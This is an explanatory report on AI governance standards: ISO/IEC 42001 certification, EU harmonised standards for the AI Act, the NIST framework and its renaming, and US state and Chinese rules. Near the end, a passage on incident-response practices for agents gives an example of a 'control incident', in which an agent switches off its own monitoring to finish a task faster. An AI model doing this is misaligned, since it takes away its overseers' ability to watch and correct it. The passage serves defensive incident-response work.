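The clauses follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, and its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess risks to the organisation and, separately, how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must also provide people, training and documents. Under clause 8, it carries out those plans and repeats the assessments when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management. Clause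 10 requires the organisation to correct failures, look for their causes and keep improving.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks found during planning.

| Group of controls | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data and computing a system uses |
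| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep a system to its intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in the annex. It chooses the controls its risks call for, adds its own if necessary, and checks its choice against the annex to make sure it has missed nothing. It records the result in its Statement of Applicability, which must also give reasons for leaving controls out. A company that only buys AI tools might leave out controls on model development. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different safeguards, and customers may not be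 able to see the differences because companies do not have to publish their statements.

None of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum rate of harmful outputs. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows safety in Annex C, among objectives such as privacy and robustness. That annex is informative, so its objectives are optional.

### What an auditor examines

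Certification audits have two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the documents.

A hypothetical company sells software for sorting job applications. In its risk assessment, it notes that the software might unfairly reject older applicants, and it plans to test for this before every release. The auditor would pick some releases and ask for the test results, the name of the person who approved them and a record of what happened after any bad result. If one release had no test, the auditor would record a nonconformity, and the company would have to find the cause and fix it.

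The auditor would not normally run the software on a fresh set of applications. If the company had tested every release with a weak method, an auditor might question the method, but the standard sets no pass mark for the results. How much an auditor notices depends on how well they understand AI.

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. It appeared in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports, so the bodies that issued the first certificates worked without it.

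Some large AI developers were among those early holders. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft followed later that year with a certificate covering Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Such a certificate is evidence that, when the auditors visited, the company had a working system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting mistakes within the stated scope. This is useful to a customer who would otherwise have only the company's word. The certificate does not cover a model's behaviour, and the public might not share the company's view of an acceptable risk. A buyer should at least check which products the scope covers and whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard.

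### Did earlier management-system standards work?

Japan's economy ministry, METI, expected ISO/IEC 42001 to help organisations develop and use AI more safely. No published study appears to have tested this yet, but decades of research on the standard's predecessors have produced moderately encouraging results.

The most relevant study, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), examined OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 replaced. The researchers linked certification records to US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. After the researchers adjusted for this, certification still led to about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses.

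*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental standard, improved compliance with government regulations. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

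None of these studies assigned certification at random. Matching and statistical controls cannot rule out that adopters already had better managers, who might have improved results without a certificate.

A randomised experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which involved 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the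 plants cut their pollution.

Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. The general rules for certification bodies treat this payment as a threat to impartiality. Accreditation provides some supervision but does not change the payment arrangement.

How far the benefits carry over to AI probably depends on the kind of harm. A company can count a chatbot's wrong answers to billing questions every month and see whether a change helped, as a factory can with injuries. The evidence gives some reason to expect that a management system would help with failures like these. It gives much less reason to expect this for rare, severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, because there may be no earlier incidents to learn from and the safeguard depends on technical methods that the standard does not supply.

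### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement on AI at a summit in Seoul, where more than 300 participants from 65 countries were expected. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments. The three bodies promised to bring "socio-technical dimensions" (how a technology affects people and institutions) into their standards, better understand how standards relate to human rights, build a more inclusive community of contributors, and work with companies and governments on training.

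None of the four commitments has a deadline or a target, so progress is hard to judge. ITU's July 2026 focus group on AI agents and the shared ISO and IEC rulebook are consistent with the statement's aims, but neither is evidence that the bodies have changed how they treat human rights. A better test of the first commitment is SC 42's planned guidance on societal concerns and ethical considerations. The committee agreed to put that project to a vote in April 2023, well before Seoul, and the guidance is still in development.

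### Who sits on the committees

Critics say large companies and rich countries dominate standards committees. Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel, which is easier for a technology company than for a charity or a small country's standards body. The standards bodies' promise in Seoul of a more inclusive community suggests that they accept at least part of this criticism.

SC 42's 2025 plan lists 19 leadership posts, from the chair to the heads of working groups. The United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. China and South Africa had one each, as did Italy, France, Switzerland and Australia. Developing countries make up about a third of the committee's members. SC 42 had held nine plenary meetings in person or in hybrid form. Two were in developing countries, China and India, and none were in Africa or Latin America.

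China has more influence than its single post suggests. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the government's count of 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors. The total includes unfinished work and comes from the agency responsible for that work. One of the published standards is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality. A Chinese official quoted in 付's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) said that EU bodies had adopted it as a technical reference for assessing AI compliance.

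The point about companies is harder to check because SC 42 reports more than 800 experts but does not break them down by employer. The rules require experts nominated by a country to act in a personal capacity, and chairs and group leaders to set aside national positions. An expert can follow these rules sincerely and still know far more about their employer's problems than about anyone else's.

The committee responds that participation is widening. Its membership grew from 65 to 75 countries in the year to September 2025. Of the 75, 49 participate fully and 26 observe. About half of the attendees at its plenary meetings now join online. Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

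Equal votes help most at the end of the process, when the text is nearly fixed. The working groups settle most of the wording earlier, and a country with ten experts can follow more drafts and answer more comments than a country with one. The rules already let a committee cap the number of experts from each country. A cap would reduce this advantage, but the group could lose some people who know the technology well. Publishing the names of experts' employers would have a smaller downside, and would let outsiders see how many experts work for the companies the standards are meant to guide.

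## European standards written to support the AI Act

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting broad "essential requirements" in law and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and standards are meant to help developers choose a measure of accuracy, run the tests and decide what result is good enough.

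JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021, writes the standards for the AI Act. In July 2026, ILNAS counted 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. Only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard normally goes through seven steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
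2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in JTC 21's working groups.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National bodies vote and collect comments, and anyone in a member country can comment without joining a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).
4. National bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
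5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.
7. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

The European Commission closely monitors the drafting of the standards but does not write them. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that seven Commission officials had observer status in JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but cannot vote.

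For the final review, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. The Commission tried it in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

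The European Parliament or a member state can formally object that a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Each cited standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law and so shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. The table illustrates this by matching Article 17 of the AI Act to clause headings in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. iTeh Standards hosts a sample of the draft.

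| Article 17 requires | Clause in the draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 |
| A framework of staff responsibilities | 5.3 |
| Procedures for data management | 8.5 |
| Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |

### What the Commission requested

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), matches most of these areas to articles of the Act. The table adds JTC 21's projects, matched by title. The projects' stages come from ILNAS's July 2026 list and later records. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. As of 21 October, European Parliament Research still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

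| Area | Article | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed 11 November 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
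| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | None named in ILNAS's list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft on sale by mid-2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

ILNAS names only about half of the committee's unfinished projects, so a robustness standard may be among the rest. The only accuracy standard on the list covers computer vision. According to the JRC brief, standards for particular types of AI would supplement general accuracy requirements, which would also cover systems such as credit-scoring software.

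The drafts also depend on one another. Some requirements in the May 2026 draft of EN 18228, the risk standard, rely on a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, ILNAS listed those subjects as three separate parts, so JTC 21 will have to correct the reference. A company cannot fully apply EN 18228 until the text it refers to is finished.

### EN 18286 on quality management

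EN 18286 sets out how a provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) should organise its work to comply with the Act. The October 2025 draft defines "quality" as compliance with all of the Act's requirements that apply to providers. An accurate system that is popular with customers could therefore fall short on quality if its provider had no way of reporting serious incidents.

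Under the draft, the provider first works out which legal requirements apply and which of its AI systems the quality management system will cover. Top managers adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities. Further clauses deal with the product from design and testing to customer use, including how the provider handles data, suppliers and later changes.

Suppose employers report, after the launch, that the hypothetical company's software for sorting job applications rejects unusually many older applicants. The company's monitoring procedure should collect these reports and trigger an investigation. The Act defines serious incidents to include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious harm to health, so the company would have to consider whether to notify the authorities. It would also have to control any changes it made to the software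 and keep records of what it did.

A company that already has a quality system for another law does not need a second one. The draft gives the example of medical-device makers, which commonly follow the quality standard ISO 13485 and can add the new requirements to their existing procedures. It also takes the provider's size into account, so a start-up would not need the same bureaucracy as a multinational.

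The draft includes guidance on consulting people about a system's effects on their fundamental rights. By talking to older job seekers, for example, the hiring-software company could find problems its engineers would miss. But the guidance is in an informative annex, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

### Draft EN 18228 on risk management

The draft risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), borrows its approach from product safety. It covers harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts where it can lead to such harm.

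The hiring-software company might apply the process as follows:

- It sets criteria for acceptable risk, such as the largest difference it will tolerate between rejection rates for equally qualified older and younger applicants.
- It identifies hazards in normal use and in misuse that it can reasonably foresee. Past hiring decisions in the training data might favour the young, and a busy employer might reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications.
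- It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, then compares the result with its criteria.
- It reduces unacceptable risks. Under Article 9 of the Act, it must first try to remove or reduce them through design, for instance by dropping data that reveals an applicant's age. For risks it cannot remove, it adds safeguards, along with information and training for employers.
- It checks that the measures work and judges both the risk left from each hazard and the overall risk that remains.
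- After the launch, it collects information from real use and repeats the analysis when necessary.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two hiring-software companies could therefore tolerate different gaps in results between age groups and both conform, if each set its criteria properly. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a horizontal standard. According to the JRC brief, standards need not prescribe specific measures for every system, but they should set clear requirements on processes and outcomes. The Commission will have to decide whether the final text constrains companies enough.

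Fundamental rights make the problem harder. A machinery maker can often estimate the probability of an injury from accident records, but there may be no equivalent record of unfair rejections, because applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. People also disagree about how severe discrimination is compared with, say, a loss of privacy. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but that annex is informative too.

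### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of their management systems. JTC 21 therefore could not save time by reusing the standard for that article.

According to the JRC brief, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If the hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants but few of them find out, the company may face little danger of lawsuits or lost sales. The risk to its objectives is low, even though the harm to applicants is serious. The draft of EN 18228 states that the standard is not for managing risks to organisations.

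The impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001 would also lead a conscientious company to consider harm to applicants. But under that standard the company largely decides which effects are acceptable, while the Act imposes specific duties on every provider of a high-risk system. According to the JRC brief, some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 would be useful for the new standard, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done part of the work needed to meet EN 18286.

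CEN and CENELEC could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026 because their agreements with ISO and IEC let them adopt international texts in full, even without a request from the Commission. The standard did not become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so the "EN" prefix does not show that a document has any legal effect.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission issued its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. This gave the experts an early start, but they had to work from a proposal that the legislators were still changing. They also struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover. According to the JRC brief, these disagreements strained the committees' decision-making.

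CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final Act. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a Council of the EU timeline gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the same timeline schedules the first mature drafts for the last quarter of 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2026 date too, having published only EN 18286 by then.

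On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee the work of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed it up by postponing new JTC 21 projects that did not serve the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. Two weeks later, they asked a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive result.

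Normally, JTC 21 would use the comments from an enquiry to improve the draft before the formal vote. If it skips the vote, it can't use those comments until the next version of the standard. The standard could therefore be published with a mistake that someone had already found during the enquiry, though the Commission might still catch it in its review. CEN-CENELEC call skipping the vote an exceptional and temporary measure. EN 18286 did have a formal approval vote, which closed in June 2026 according to iTeh Standards.

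The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The risk-management standard will probably miss this target. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry closed only on 11 November, leaving seven weeks in the year to finish and publish the text.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, EN 18228 would gain legal effect between May and September 2027, depending on whether one counts from the date of the draft or the start of the German enquiry. This is a rough estimate from a single case. Skipping the vote could shorten the process, and a poor result in the Commission's review could lengthen it.

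### The new dates for high-risk systems

By 2026, companies' legal duties were approaching, but the standards meant to explain how to meet them were not ready. The EU therefore postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. National authorities had also been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for checking AI systems.

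| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the regulation's adoption date, but the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July, gives 8 July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

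The delay spares companies from guessing how authorities will interpret the law, but it postpones protection for the people the Act is meant to protect. A job applicant who faces a biased system, for example, must wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards, although other laws against discrimination still apply. If EN 18228 is cited in September 2027, hiring-software companies will have about three months to adapt to the final text. They can prepare using the draft, but it may change.

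Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue common specifications, which are technical rules of its own, if the requested standards are late or inadequate. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, the Commission said that it had no plans to issue any but might publish guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. The Commission argued that standards written by a committee reflect the state of the art and a consensus among companies and other groups. Common specifications might arrive sooner, but they could lose some of that knowledge and support.

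### Private committees and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can affect how courts and regulators apply the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was failing to make the drafting of AI standards transparent and accountable.

The complaint relied partly on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them and how. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, and it wanted consultants to have to name the clients they represented. The group also said that a few large companies dominated the work, and it called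 for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On this view, the public has no special claim to drafts or minutes, and the Commission must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude employees of companies that make AI systems, along with their technical knowledge.

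The last argument is persuasive against banning such experts, but much less so against naming their employers. JTC 21's online platform currently shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also does not allow participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

This secrecy makes the charge of corporate dominance hard to test. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But it also said it had no official statistics, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform with restricted access. The "independents" could include consultants who work for AI companies. Even an accurate headcount would not show who wrote the most text or won the important arguments.

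There is some evidence that organisations other than large companies influence the standards. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and EN 18228. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund such organisations, with operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants must cover standards on every subject, however, and the Commission acknowledged that the length and cost of projects still make participation difficult.

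European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho was not fully satisfied by the reply. In her April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, although the Commission had treated the answer as clear.

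Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which are not legally binding.

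## National frameworks in the United States, China and other countries

The United States has no general law on AI safety, and its best-known national document, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. China makes some of its AI standards compulsory. South Korea has a general AI law, while Britain, Japan and Singapore rely mainly on guidance.

### The NIST framework

Congress asked NIST for the AI Risk Management Framework in a 2020 law, and the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023. Stanley's NIST slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, list its intended users as organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework's definition of risk covers good consequences as well as bad ones.

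The framework's core is a list of 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim at, grouped under four functions. The examples in the table apply them to the hypothetical company that sells software for sorting job applications.

| Function | What the organisation does | Outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | 19 | Name a manager who can block a release |
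| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect | 18 | Record that busy employers may reject low-ranked applicants unread |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 | Compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first, and acts | 13 | Withdraw a version that rejects too many older applicants |

According to NIST, the Govern function applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life cycle.

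NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which tell the organisation what to look for when it maps and measures risks. A trustworthy system:

- does its intended job, and does it consistently
- does not endanger people, property or the environment
- withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- has people who answer for it and are open about how it works
- produces results that people can explain and understand
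- protects personal privacy
- treats people fairly, because its makers have looked for harmful bias and dealt with it

These can conflict. The hiring-software company cannot easily check for age bias without collecting applicants' ages, which takes away some of their privacy. NIST leaves such choices to the organisation and does not say how much risk is acceptable.

### Profiles and generative AI

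A profile adapts NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* to one setting or type of technology. The framework describes profiles as applying its functions and outcomes according to the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. An organisation can write its own profiles. It might describe its current practice in one and its goal in another, then base a work plan on the gap between them.

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers models that produce text, images and other content. It names 12 risks that these models create or make worse. Some, such as harmful bias and threats to privacy, were already familiar. Others reflect what chatbots and image generators can do, such as confidently stating false things ("confabulation"), helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and producing abusive images.

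The profile attaches more than 200 suggested actions to the framework's outcomes, with particular emphasis on testing before release, tracing where content came from and disclosing incidents. It is much more specific than the framework, but the actions are optional and, like the framework, it has no pass marks.

### Agents, infrastructure and security controls

NIST's standards work in 2026 has focused on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. On 17 February, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The initiative aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents from different companies can work together securely.

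The first steps were mostly requests for advice. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), CAISI asked for comments on agents' security weaknesses and planned listening sessions with banks, hospitals and schools. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how a company could verify an agent's identity and limit what it may do. If an agent can pay invoices, for example, the company needs to know which agent made a payment and who authorised it. None of these steps is binding, though Pillsbury expects the results to influence purchasing and the supervision of regulated industries. Schlenoff noted in slides for a keynote at an ANSI summit that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

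NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, describes the plan. The profile would help operators tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. For example, an operator might require software that balances loads on a power grid to "degrade gracefully", which means losing performance gradually in bad conditions and alerting its human supervisors instead of failing suddenly.

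Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, among the sector's needs. Many current AI models do not behave this way, so the profile will have to explain when an operator should avoid such models and when a conventional safety system around them is enough. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) invited standards experts to suggest existing documents that the profile should match.

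In August 2025, NIST proposed security control overlays for AI. Each overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and adapts them to a particular use of AI. The proposed uses include generative AI, single agents and groups of agents. Under one of the catalogue's general rules, users should have no more access than they need. An overlay for agents might explain how to apply that rule to software that chooses its own next step. Federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, so the overlays could come to matter more to them than the voluntary framework does.

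Other NIST documents cover incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents as one of the next tasks.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document covers five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. An agent that switched off its own monitoring to finish a task faster would qualify, but if a hacker had told it to do so, the event would be an ordinary security breach.

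On 24 November the centre also asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain by using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). All this work is separate from the federal framework for testing frontier models before release, which the government has not published.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The "SI" in these recent titles stands for "Super Intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability, but US government documents now use it for any AI. A NIST report on "SI systems" can therefore apply to a simple program that scores loan applications.

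The change comes from the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. According to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 and announced the new term at the United Nations a week before signing the order. The stated reason is that "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's promise and growing capabilities.

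The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that existing US law gives artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress to consider.

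NIST edited its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. The page has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST documents now use the name CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in place of CAISI. No announcement seems to have explained the new name, but the two are almost certainly the same centre.

NIST has also changed the number of its guide to attacks on machine learning. It published the guide in March 2025 as AI 100-2. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, for comment until 18 December, under the same title but numbered SP 2400-102. Someone who searches a database for "NIST AI 100" will find the old edition but not the new one.

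The order binds only the federal executive branch. Giella reported that California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The order also does not affect ISO and IEC's vocabulary. Dickey concluded in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change legal definitions for now but complicates the work of companies that manage AI compliance. A company with customers in Washington and Brussels may need both terms in its documents. Searching for both terms is the safest way to find US guidance.

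### The draft of version 2.0

NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026 and called it the successor to version 1.0. The name follows the September order. NIST's illustration of the draft still shows the four functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Some changes to the content were likely because the White House had ordered them more than a year earlier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The website for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice about this instruction. The plan names NIST in over 25 actions, according to NIST (2026).

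The instruction clearly affects one group of outcomes under Govern in version 1.0, which asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST would almost certainly have to change it. The effect on the seventh characteristic, fairness, is less clear, because the Action Plan does not mention bias testing, and a test of whether software rejects qualified older applicants concerns the product's errors. The generative AI profile could need more rewriting than the framework, because its 12 risks include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

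Version 1.0 remains the latest final text until NIST finishes version 2.0. A contract that requires a supplier to follow "the NIST framework" should specify the version.

### In and out of Colorado law

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave legal force to a voluntary framework, but the state soon took that force away. The act covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, and required those using such systems to run a risk-management programme. The act named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging the programme.

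The same two documents appeared in the act's affirmative defence. To use it, a company had to find and fix the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be complying with the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. For example, if the hiring-software company had discovered age bias in its own tests and corrected it, it could have raised the defence if the state's attorney general sued over the earlier rejections. If a journalist had discovered the bias first, following the framework would probably not have been enough.

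The company would also have had to prove its compliance. This is fairly simple for ISO/IEC 42001, which has requirements and certificates, but harder for the NIST framework, which has neither. A court would therefore have had to decide how many of the NIST framework's 72 outcomes were enough.

No court ever ruled on this, because Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The replacement drops both the risk-management programme and the defence. It mainly requires companies to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct errors and ask for human review. Rejected applicants may find these rights easier to use than a duty of care that only the attorney general could enforce. But companies lost a legal reason to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

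The NIST framework is still used in state law elsewhere. A Texas act in force since January 2026 gives a similar defence to companies that find a violation themselves and substantially comply with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act cites the most recent version of the profile by its full title, which includes the words "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST reissues the profile under an "SI" title, a court would probably treat it as the same document, but a defendant might have to argue that it is.

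### China

In China, the prefix "GB" in a standard's number means that the standard is mandatory, and companies may not sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet it. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The main committee for AI safety is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works closely with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

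TC260 published its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework sorts risks into those from the technology itself (such as flawed training data), those from its use, and wider effects on society. It matches these risks with technical and organisational measures. The second version pays more attention to extreme risks, including loss of human control. The framework is partly a plan for TC260, since the committee can turn a general measure into a detailed standard.

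China's content-labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. Four government agencies issued rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content, and the standard specifies how. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The height of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code. Files must also contain hidden data identifying the content as AI-generated and naming the company that produced it. An inspector can check all of these requirements by measurement or with a short program, which is rarely possible for standards on fairness or robustness.

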